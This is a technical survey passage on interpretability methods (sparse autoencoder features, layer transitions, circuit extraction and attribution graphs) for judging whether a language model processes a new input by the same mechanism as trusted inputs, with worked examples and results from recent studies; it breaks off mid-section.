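Comparing activations is much faster than computing the influence score, but the distance between two activations doesn't show what differs between the inputs. Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a short list of features, many of which people can read as concepts, such as company earnings or software updates. A tester can then see which features a new input shares with trusted inputs and look up the rest.

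### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a layer represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to share units. To undo this mixing, researchers train a second, small network on the activations of one layer. For an activation h, this sparse autoencoder computes

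z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder weights W_enc produce one number per feature, and there are many more features than units. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. The rest are the strengths of the active features. The decoder W_dec holds one direction per feature, and these directions together form the dictionary. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. The error term h − ĥ is the part of h that the reconstruction misses, and training penalizes its size.

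Suppose a layer has two units and a dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with k = 1 and no constants. On the activation (3.2, 4.1), the encoder takes the dot product with each direction and gets 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. It keeps only the third feature, which has the largest value. The reconstruction is 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), and the error term is (0.08, −0.06).

### Comparing the active features of two inputs

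The simplest comparison is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one. If two inputs each activate 50 features and share 40, then 60 features are active on at least one input, and the overlap is 40/60, or 0.67.

This value depends on the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrower features may replace one broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose ten of the 40 shared features split by context, so that a feature for percentages becomes one for percentages in financial news and another for percentages in medical articles. If the first input is financial and the second medical, they activate different versions of these ten features. Each input still activates 50 features, but they share only 30, so the overlap falls to 30/70, or 0.43. The model still processes both inputs the same way,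 so an overlap threshold chosen for one dictionary may not work for another.

A weighted form takes the strengths into account. It divides the sum of the smaller strengths by the sum of the larger ones:

Σ min(x_i, y_i) / Σ max(x_i, y_i).

If one input activates two features with strengths 10 and 1, and another activates the same two with strengths 1 and 10, the Jaccard overlap is 1 and the weighted overlap is 2/20, or 0.1.

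Another test counts the new input's active features that were never active on the trusted set. Suppose the features are the max program's three middle units and the trusted set contains only triples that the program accepts because b is largest. Only the second unit is ever active on these. The ordinary triple (3, 900, 5) then activates no new features, while (9, 8, 9), which the program accepts for the rare reason, activates two. The count classifies both correctly, which plain distance couldn't do. But if the trusted set also includes the rejected triple (8, 2, 5), which activates all three units, no feature can be new, so the count misses (9, 8, 9). In real models the count seems to add little to activation distance. In Johnston and colleagues' tests on quirky models, the two had almost the same pattern of successes and failures (a correlation of 0.99).

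### Transitions between layers

A new input may activate a new combination of features even if each feature has been active on some trusted input. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, used combinations of features across adjacent layers to detect off-topic requests. Their detector is meant for a company that deploys a general language model for one purpose and wants to reject or reroute other requests. It needs only examples of in-domain text.

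1. Run a text through the model and record the activation after each layer for every token.
2. Rewrite each activation with a ready-made sparse autoencoder of about 16,000 features for that layer, and average each feature's strength over the tokens.
3. Drop the features that are active on a large share of all text, then keep the ten strongest in each layer.
4. On the in-domain texts, count C(i, j), the number of texts in which feature i is among the ten in one layer and feature j is among the ten in the next. Let N(i) be the sum of these counts over all j.
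5. Estimate how likely j is to follow i as p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD), where D is the number of features and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having probability zero.
6. Score a new text by the average of −log p(j | i) over all its pairs and layers. A high score marks the text as out-of-domain.

Suppose feature i is among the top ten on 1,000 in-domain texts, so N(i) is 10,000, and feature j follows it on 800 of them. With α = 1 and D = 16,384, the pair contributes 3.5 to the average. If j had never followed i on the in-domain texts, the pair would contribute 10.2.

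Shaheen and Mendelson tested the method on two open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their baseline, the likelihood ratio, requires fine-tuning a copy of the model on the in-domain texts and measuring how much more probable a new text is under the copy than under the original. The table gives the AUROCs.

| In-domain texts | Out-of-domain texts | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
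|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Newsgroup posts | Whole film reviews | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| One category of news (average of four) | The other three categories | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Requests about music, books and films | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 150 specific kinds of request | Requests of other kinds | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

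The transition score is clearly better on news categories and worse or no better elsewhere. It has the practical advantage of requiring no fine-tuning.

Transitions between features are more informative than single features. In a simpler version of the method, which only recorded what had occurred on the in-domain texts, single features gave an AUROC of 0.84, pairs from adjacent layers 0.92, and triples 0.91. Two more elaborate sequence models did no better than counting pairs. It is less clear whether sparse features are needed. When Shaheen and Mendelson replaced them with the 32 strongest raw units per layer, the AUROC of one of the sequence models fell from 0.91 to 0.75. But this is a weak way to use raw activations, and the main comparisons leave out Mahalanobis distance on the full activation.

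They attribute the poor result in the last row to the resolution of the dictionary. Many of the 150 kinds of request activate overlapping sets of features, so the transitions can't separate them. A dictionary that is too coarse therefore produces false matches, the opposite of the false mismatches that feature splitting causes when a dictionary is too fine. The variety of the in-domain requests may also have contributed, since they range from banking to mechanical instructions and probably make most transitions look familiar. If so, the method would have similar trouble with the broad trusted set of a general-purpose assistant.

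The errors on news articles suggest that the score tracks the topic of a text. With business news as the domain, the technology articles that the score accepted most confidently were mostly about earnings, such as higher profits at Intel. With technology news as the domain, it accepted business articles about software releases. These matches are reasonable, but the tests didn't measure what the model would do with a text, so they show only that the score detects unusual topics.

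### Sparse features in image classifiers

Work on images allows a more direct comparison with older out-of-distribution scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of an image classifier. They scored each new image by the cosine similarity between its features and the average features of its predicted class, averaged over the layers. On a vision Transformer, this score had an average AUROC of 0.924 over eight out-of-distribution datasets, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance, the best of seven baselines. On an older kind of network, the gap was only 0.896 to 0.893.

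Most of the gain on the Transformer came from easy datasets, such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays. On the two hardest datasets, the method and relative Mahalanobis distance scored almost the same, with 0.726 each on one and 0.873 against 0.872 on the other. Part of the gain came from using several layers. Using several layers improved a nearest-neighbor score even more, with or without sparse features, although its final performance was lower than the method's.

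*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) examined which features foreign images activate. Its autoencoder represents an activation of 768 numbers using 128 active features out of 7,680. The core features of each of the 1,000 classes were those with the highest average strength on its training images, and the Jaccard overlap between the core sets of different classes was close to zero. When the classifier labeled a foreign nature photograph as a plant pot, the photograph activated the core features for plant pots and hardly any of those for an unrelated class. The strengths were lower and more evenly spread than for real plant pots.

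This suggests that the classifier handles foreign images with the same features as ordinary ones, only more weakly, and gets them wrong because the features don't fit. The evidence comes from activations, not ablation, so it doesn't establish that these features caused the answer. Still, comparing only which features are active could miss many foreign images. Oh and colleagues instead divide the strengths of the core features by their total and compare the resulting profile P with the class average Q, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σ P_i log(P_i/Q_i). If the class average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an image with strengths (3, 1.5, 0.5) has the same profile and scores 0, while one with strengths (4, 3, 3) scores 0.17.

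At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, their score accepted 41.0 percent of foreign ones, compared with 43.4 percent for relative Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.873 against 0.876. Like most tests of older scores, both studies tested whether the score separates two sources of images, not whether it predicts the classifier's errors.

### One text in several languages

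Testers can use translations as pairs of inputs that mean the same but share few or no words. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude sometimes uses a conceptual space shared between languages. They took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded every feature active anywhere in each version. The features came from a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a model's component from its input. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

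Overlap has to be compared with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs because some features are active on almost any text. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while many in the middle layers were shared between languages. Comparing a French request with English tests in an early layer could therefore give a false mismatch. Shaheen and Mendelson also found that texts from one domain overlapped most in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that shared representations also form in models trained without English or any other dominant language.

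Individual features can still be specific to one language. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature in Gemma 2 9B that identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its automatically generated description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't mention that limit.

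### Different training runs, different features

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights and paired up their features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. By this rule, two autoencoders with 32,000 features each shared 42 percent of their features on the small model Pythia 160M, and two with 131,000 features each shared 30 percent on Llama 3 8B. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, so a feature with a clear meaning may still not reappear in another run.

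A comparison between two inputs uses a single dictionary, so features don't need to match across training runs. But the result can depend on the choice of dictionary. Suppose two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a dictionary with exactly these two directions, the inputs share no features and the overlap is 0. Another dictionary might contain the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each scaled to length 1. The first activation then combines the first two directions and the second combines the first and third, so the inputs share one of three features and the overlap is 1/3. Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly.

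In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a probability of about 0.75 of reappearing in another. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, as if each run had learned different directions within it. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

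A tester could therefore compare inputs on stable features only, although finding them takes many training runs. This would most improve the count of features never active on the trusted set. Unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 percent. In a trusted set of 500 independent tokens, a feature active on 0.18 percent of tokens would be missing 41 percent of the time, and one active on 0.44 percent would be missing 11 percent of the time. Many of the features that looked new would then be rare ones that another training run wouldn't have produced.

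Feature absorption causes a different kind of false mismatch. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary with a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The specific feature may activate on "lion" in place of the general one. "Lion" and "lamp" then don't share the first-letter feature, even if the model uses that letter in the same way for both.

The error term can also hide differences between inputs. If two inputs have the same active features with the same strengths, every comparison in this section treats them as identical, even if their errors differ greatly. A rare mechanism with no feature in the dictionary would show up only in the error, so it may be worth scoring the error itself, as the reconstruction-based scores in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison do.

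### Sparse features against plain probes

If sparse features captured what a model represents better than raw activations do, a classifier trained on them should hold up better on unfamiliar inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They trained some classifiers, called probes, on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations and others on its sparse features. Under ordinary conditions, choosing the best method on validation data gave a slightly lower average score when the options included sparse probes as well as five standard methods.

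Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test inputs on eight tasks, for example by translating them or altering names, and probes on raw activations generally did better than probes on sparse autoencoder features. One possible reason was that the sparse autoencoder probes relied on features that only happened to correlate with the answer. To test this, the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks they tried, much less than it had fallen when the inputs changed. The main problem was that relevant features, such as one for living rooms, didn't respond to the changed inputs.

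In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders also did worse than plain probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Partly for this reason, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Probes need labeled examples, so these results don't directly measure how well an overlap score would work. They do show that sparse features can fail to generalize to unfamiliar inputs, which is where a tester would need them. The features' readable descriptions are still useful for finding out what a model relies on. One feature distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82 while responding mainly to punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a period. They could have found the same shortcut by running a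 plain probe over ordinary text and looking at where its output was highest.

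## Circuit overlap between inputs and between tasks

Two inputs can activate the same features even if the model doesn't use those features to reach its answers, so comparing circuits should be more informative. A circuit is a small set of model parts, with the connections between them, that researchers select because changing those parts changes the answer. If the model uses the same circuit for a new input as for the tested inputs, it presumably handles them by the same mechanism. Two studies from 2026 show that this inference can fail in either direction. Unrelated tasks can have largely the same circuit, and researchers can get a different circuit every time they extract one from a model that does a single simple task.

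### How researchers extract a circuit

A language model's main parts are attention heads and MLP blocks (layers of neurons that process each token separately). Each part reads from a running vector and adds its output to that vector, so it can influence every later part. Researchers therefore treat the model as a graph, with the parts as nodes and the routes from each part to later ones as edges. A circuit is a small piece of this graph.

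In the best-known example, a model is given "When Ann and Tom got to the park, Tom threw a ball to" and should complete it with the name "Ann". According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a circuit that earlier researchers found for this task in GPT-2 Small uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. With only this circuit working normally, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the whole model.

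Activation patching, the basic method for finding such parts, takes three runs of the model. The first uses a clean input, and the second uses a corrupted input, which resembles the clean one but has a different right answer. The third repeats the clean run but copies one part's output from the corrupted run. If the answer changes, the part matters for whatever distinguishes the two inputs. In the two-number network, let the clean input be (7, 3), with middle activations (4, 3), and the corrupted input be (2, 5), with middle activations (0, 5). Copying the first unit's value of 0 into the clean run changes the answer from 7 to 3. Copying the second unit's value of 5 instead changes it to 9.

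Patching takes one run for every part. The model Qwen3 4B has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, so testing all of them on 1,000 inputs would take more than a million runs. Attribution patching, which Johnston and colleagues used on quirky models, estimates all the effects at once:

ê = (a(x′) − a(x))ᵀ ∂L(x)/∂a.

Here a(x) is the part's output on the clean input x, a(x′) is its output on the corrupted input x′, and L is the score of the right answer. The estimate fails where the slope at the clean input is zero. Suppose a part outputs its input u unchanged, and L is u − 3, or zero if that is negative. If u is 2 on the clean input and 6 on the corrupted one, patching raises L from 0 to 3, but the slope at u = 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero.

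Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) avoids this by averaging the slope over m points on the straight line between the two inputs:

ê = (a(x′) − a(x))ᵀ · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a, with k running from 0 to m − 1.

The vectors z and z′ represent the tokens of the clean and corrupted inputs. In the example with m = 5, the points are u = 6, 5.2, 4.4, 3.6 and 2.8. The slope is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the last, so the estimate is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, close to the true effect of 3. Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. It holds attention patterns fixed and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input.

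Both methods score every part of the network, but the experimenter chooses what share of the parts, starting with the highest-scoring, to count as the circuit. If that share is fixed, every input gets a circuit of the same size.

### Different tasks, nearly the same components

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how well circuits distinguish tasks. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights and six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, completing names, answering multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, and answering easy and hard science exam questions. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, once from whole components (heads and MLP blocks) and once from single neurons. In the main results, a circuit is the 10 percent of components or neurons with the highest scores.

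The task circuit S_P contains the parts that occur in at least a share P of these 1,000 circuits. If C_i is the circuit of example i, then

Reuse@P = average over i of |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|.

Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B}, {A, B} and {A, C}. With P at 50 percent, the task circuit is {A, B}, which covers all of the first two circuits and half of the third, so Reuse@50% is 0.83. With P at 100 percent, the task circuit is {A}, which covers half of each circuit, so Reuse@100% is 0.5.

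A part may recur on every example of a task only because the model needs it for every task. To check this, Li and Subramani set the outputs of a task's circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 other examples of the task, then did the same on those examples with the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the loss from removing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the others. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 78 points on average, the gap is 2 points. They also compared each task circuit with a random set of parts of the same size and kinds.

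| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse@50% (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss compared with removing random parts (share of normal accuracy) | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap (points of accuracy) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent within a task, and removing those found by EAP-IG considerably hurts performance on that task, but removing another task's circuit hurts it about as much. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets that each contain a tenth of a model's components.

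Most of this overlap consists of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so the top tenth contains about 24 components, and on most tasks nearly all of them are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. The comparison with random components is also hard to interpret for the Gemma models, because a circuit with nearly all the MLP blocks leaves almost none for the random set. In Llama 3.2 3B, where heads make up more of each circuit, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks.

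Looking only at the parts in one task's circuit but not another's didn't help much. Removing these parts generally hurt other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained them. The exception was addition, where removing them reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

A tester who compared component circuits could therefore get a false match between a sum and a science question. The problem also affects earlier research on shared mechanisms. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the name-completion circuit shares 78 percent of its heads with the circuit for a task about colored objects. Li and Subramani object that this overlap may only mean that the model needs those heads for every task.

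### Neurons and sparse features

Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across examples of the same task. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for one example contains about 24,000 neurons, but on average only about 2,200 neurons appear in at least half of a task's circuits. A tester who took this low overlap at face value would find false mismatches between examples of the same task.

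However, Reuse@P doesn't compare two inputs directly, and it can make circuits look more different than they are. Suppose every neuron in a task's circuits occurs in 40 percent of them. Reuse@50% is then zero, although any two circuits share about 40 percent of their neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.25. A tester would need the overlap between pairs of inputs, within a task and between tasks, but the study doesn't report this at this level.

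Sparse features didn't resolve the trade-off either. On Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that feature circuits were as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, with an average Reuse@50% of 17 percent, compared with 9 percent for neuron circuits. Most of the difference came from addition. A dictionary four times as large did not improve the results on the three tasks they tried.

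On a name-completion task, removing the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 percent. Removing each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, which divides its probability by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the wording of the prompt template, while the features that pick the name vary from example to example. A new prompt with the same wording could therefore match the trusted prompts on every shared feature even if the model chose the name by a different mechanism.

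### Two methods, two circuits

The choice of extraction method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. The two methods' component scores for one example had a rank correlation of only 0.36.

The contrast between components and neurons appeared with both methods, and also when Li and Subramani replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros, but the particular parts identified were not the same. The claim that two inputs use the same circuit is therefore incomplete unless it names the method and the kind of part, and these experiments don't determine which method is right. The models were also small, and no task required a long or multi-step answer.

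### One copying task, seventy-five circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed, unlike Li and Subramani, and varied how common the words were. The model sees five random tokens, a target token, ten other random tokens and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. In the corrupted version, random tokens replace the second appearance of the five, so there is nothing to copy.

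The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, matched word lengths across the bands, and added a control condition that sampled from all four. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, they drew three datasets per condition and extracted a circuit from each. This gave 75 circuits, each based on about 1,000 sequences.

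They used ACDC, an automatic method that starts from the whole graph and removes edges one at a time. Removing an edge here means that the receiving part gets the sender's output from the corrupted run. ACDC drops the edge if the model's output probabilities remain close enough to the original ones:

KL(p_model ‖ p_circuit without the edge) < τ,

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and τ is a threshold. In the models above 70 million weights, each circuit kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy. Removing the circuit's edges reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

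The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the edges of two circuits, for pairs from the same band and pairs from different bands. The last two columns relate to the tests described next.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy of the strict core, as a share of the full circuit's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 71% |
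| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 14% |

Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. A researcher might conclude from these numbers alone that the models copy rare and common words by partly different mechanisms.

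### Moving edges from one band to another

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that conclusion by starting with the strict core, the edges present in the circuits of all five conditions, and adding the edges specific to one band. They measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the edges' own band. In the 1.4B model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97 percent.

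The paper defines the added edges as those found for only one band. But in every model, adding them raised accuracy on that band by exactly the gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the test may have added every edge outside the core. Either way, the edges raised accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on that one.

When the core was defined more loosely, as the edges present in at least three of the five conditions, it recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in all models above 70M. The 70M model could barely do the task, with accuracy of 30 to 67 percent depending on the band, so its results are harder to interpret.

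Even repeated extractions from one band gave different circuits. In the 1.4B model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit did as well on the data drawn for another extraction as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Suppose a network computes an answer twice, in units p and q, and outputs the larger result. Removing either unit changes nothing as long as the other works. If tiny differences in the data lead one extraction to drop p and another to drop q, the two circuits have no unit in common, although the network computes the answer the same way both times.

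Some evidence remains for a small difference between bands. The edges had an accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on their own band, which was statistically significant in all five models. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the outputs on removed edges with zeros, but the larger models then scored close to chance, so an advantage would have been hard to detect in them. When the researchers used averages instead of zeros, the advantage was as large as 0.07 but not significant.

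Circuits from common words also did worse on rare words than circuits from rare words did on common ones. In the 1.4B model, the accuracies were 72 and 92 percent, respectively. The difference probably arose because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

### Keeping a connection or keeping a whole part

Whether these differences show up depends on which of two methods researchers use to test a circuit. Suppose an attention head sends its output to ten later parts of the network, and the circuit includes only one of those ten connections, or edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps the clean signal on that edge and sends the corrupted signal along the other nine. Source-level evaluation keeps the clean signal on all ten because the head belongs to the circuit.

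In the 1.4B model, the strict core reached about 12 percent accuracy at the edge level and about 97 percent at the source level. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost complete under the more lenient source-level test, which most circuit studies have used, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. The source-level test also doesn't show how many different sets of edges would work equally well, since quite different sets can start from the same heads.

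### Swapping activations and a task with two mechanisms

Transfer of edges shows that the circuits are interchangeable, but the model could still represent rare and common words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions. They copied the running vector at the last token from a run on one frequency band into a run on another and checked whether the model then gave the answer from the first run. In the models with more than 70M parameters, it did so at least 94 percent of the time at the best layer. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

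This number is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears, because in the 160M and 410M models the best layer was the last one, where the running vector may already contain the chosen answer. If it does, copying the vector would show only that the bands represent the answer in the same form, not that the model found it by the same steps. Processing did differ in that the models settled on their answer later for rare words, about 78 to 90 percent of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72 percent for common words. The researchers couldn't identify the cause.

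A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect differences that exist. The researchers therefore built a positive control by training small transformers on two rules for the same kind of prompt. One starting token told the model to copy from the prompt, and another told it to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the model, with attention heads needed for copying and MLP blocks for the table.

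In these six models, two circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and two circuits for different rules by 0.21. The overlap expected by chance for circuits of these sizes is 0.14. Edges for one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −6 percent.

The overlap figures needed a transfer test to show whether circuits shared a mechanism. Circuits for two different mechanisms in the small transformers overlapped by 0.21, and apparently interchangeable circuits in Pythia 1.4B overlapped by 0.37, so no obvious cutoff separates the two cases. Overlap is easier to interpret when compared with the overlap between repeated extractions. In the control, different rules cut it from 0.79 to 0.21, while in Pythia 1.4B different bands cut it only from 0.385 to 0.366. Even that small drop was statistically reliable, and only the transfer test indicated how little it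 mattered for what the circuits could do.

The control was a constructed case with a sharp split between the mechanisms, so it doesn't show that the method would find competing mechanisms that arise naturally. Bayat Makou and colleagues also state that their negative result can't rule out a small accuracy advantage. The transfer test had an 80 percent chance of detecting one only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The circuits also consist of edges between whole heads and MLP blocks, summed over all token positions. If the model used the same edge at different positions for different bands, or sent different information along it, the test would probably not detect the difference.

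The pattern held on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a noun of the other number comes between them. Transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 percent, and only one of the five models had a reliable advantage on its own band. But the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, so that part of the first result seems to be specific to copying. The researchers didn't repeat the interchange tests.

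### Families of prompts within one task

Different information on the same edge does occur, at least on name completion. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, extracted a circuit for every single prompt with a method called ACC++, which needs one run of the model and no corrupted input. It explains why an attention head attends from one token to another. The head computes the score

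x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the running vectors of the two tokens and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions. Each earlier part's output along one of these directions is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the head's attention and removes them from the top until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the edges of the circuit, and the method then repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them.

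The researchers compared prompts by the Jaccard overlap of these edges, counting each edge together with its direction. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two groups, according to whether the person who acts in the second part of the prompt is named first or second in the opening. The rest of the wording made little difference. In Pythia 160M, the circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording.

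GPT-2 Small used the same head to copy the right name to the output for both groups, but the signals that guided the head differed. When the right name came second, several earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When the right name came first, the copying head relied on more general cues about repeated structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63 percent of such descriptions for GPT-2 Small passed a statistical test, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

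A similar split appeared across languages. The multilingual model mGPT completed names in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with largely the same components. Its circuits grouped by name order first and by language second, and pairs of related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation with genetic distance between the languages was 0.88, but there were only six pairs.

The two name orders count as one mechanism if the comparison is between heads, but as two if it is between signals. Franco and colleagues treat them as different mechanisms but, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, didn't test whether a circuit from one group works on prompts from the other. Redundancy could therefore explain some of the difference. Franco and colleagues also traced only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the difference had no bearing on whether the answers were right. A tester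 whose trusted prompts all had one name order might see low overlap on the other order and distrust correct answers.

### Running an old circuit on new prompts

Per-prompt circuits come closest of these approaches to what a tester needs because they allow a score for a single new input, such as the share of its circuit that falls within the trusted set's circuit. Other researchers have tested whether overlap predicts accuracy on arithmetic problems written in words. A tester could also run a transfer test, keeping only the trusted circuit and checking whether it still produces the right answer on the new input. An earlier experiment on name completion shows how this test can go wrong.

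*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests a known circuit in GPT-2 Small on altered prompts. Other researchers had described the circuit as dropping whichever name occurs twice and returning the other. The altered prompts mention both names twice, as in "When Ann and Tom got to the park, Ann was happy. Tom threw a ball to", or mention the right name three times. The described method should fail on these prompts, but GPT-2 Small still preferred the right name on about 89 percent of those that mention each name twice.

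New circuits extracted from the altered prompts contained all the heads of the original one. They shared 92 percent of its edges for the prompts with two mentions of each name and 85 percent for the prompts with three mentions of the right name. Judged by overlap, the model seemed to use the same mechanism. The original circuit also passed the transfer test, but it outperformed the full model. On the prompts with three mentions, it preferred the right name by 3.17 logits, compared with 1.23 for the full model.

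Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how they tested the circuit. To run it alone, they replaced everything outside it with average values. This removed the information about every name except the second mention of the wrong name, so the heads that suppress a repeated name could suppress only that name. In the full model, one of these heads split its attention between the two repeated names. Running only the circuit would have produced almost perfect answers on prompts where the full model's margin had fallen by 65 percent.

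## Attribution graphs compared across prompts

Whole attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, since each can do several unrelated jobs. An attribution graph is a finer-grained circuit for one output on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly sparse features, and its edges estimate how much each node contributed to later ones. A tester could compare the graph for a new prompt with the graphs for trusted prompts, including the connections between features, which a measure of feature overlap alone would leave out.

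### Building the graph for one prompt

The best-known version of the method comes from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a small 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. An MLP block is hard to trace because its output is not a simple sum of contributions from its inputs, so the paper replaces it with sparse features.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the running vector at one layer and adds to the predicted outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and every later one.
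2. Put the features in place of the MLP blocks. The largest transcoder for the small model still gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which left out prompts where the model was wrong or more than 80 percent confident.
3. For the prompt under study, add back the transcoder's error terms. Also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalization factors at their values from the original run. The outputs now match the original model's exactly on this prompt.
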